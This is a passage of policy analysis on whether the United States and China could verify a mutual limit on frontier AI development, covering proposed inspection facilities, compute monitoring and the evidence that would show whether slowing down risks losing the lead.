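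The Institute for Progress proposes preparing to verify an agreement before deciding whether to make one. It wants the government's AI testing centre and industry to lead a consortium that would build test equipment and a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully check. It also proposes prizes for inventors and research programmes at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing power without the other country's cooperation. American officials would use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for rapid AI progress.

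The burden of these preparations would be small compared with the harm of losing a race or accepting a treaty that nobody could check. They would also give the government a better idea of whether a mutual limit is practical. The two countries could start with a modest step, such as letting each other's experts try to detect a forbidden training run in a test facility that holds no secrets.

### What would settle the question

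An official deciding whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead to China would learn most from tests of both countries' best unreleased models on the same AI research tasks, but no such results are public. There are also no public figures on how much computing power Chinese companies use for research or how much of that research AI directs. Such figures would show whether the companies could turn a good model into faster progress.

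Anthropic's decision to hold back its new frontier models offers a partial test of how much Chinese progress depends on copying American models. If several American developers did the same for six months and Chinese models kept improving just as fast, that would suggest the dependence is small. If Chinese progress slowed, a limit on American developers would look less risky, although a chip shortage could also explain the slowdown.

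The United States would have to offer a mutual limit with specific terms to find out whether China would accept one. If China refused to allow any inspection, the case for relying on chip controls and a larger lead would be stronger. If it agreed to a trial inspection, it would show some willingness to be checked, but this could not prove that it had no hidden facility elsewhere. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme, or show what Xi would do if he believed a Chinese company was about to take the lead.
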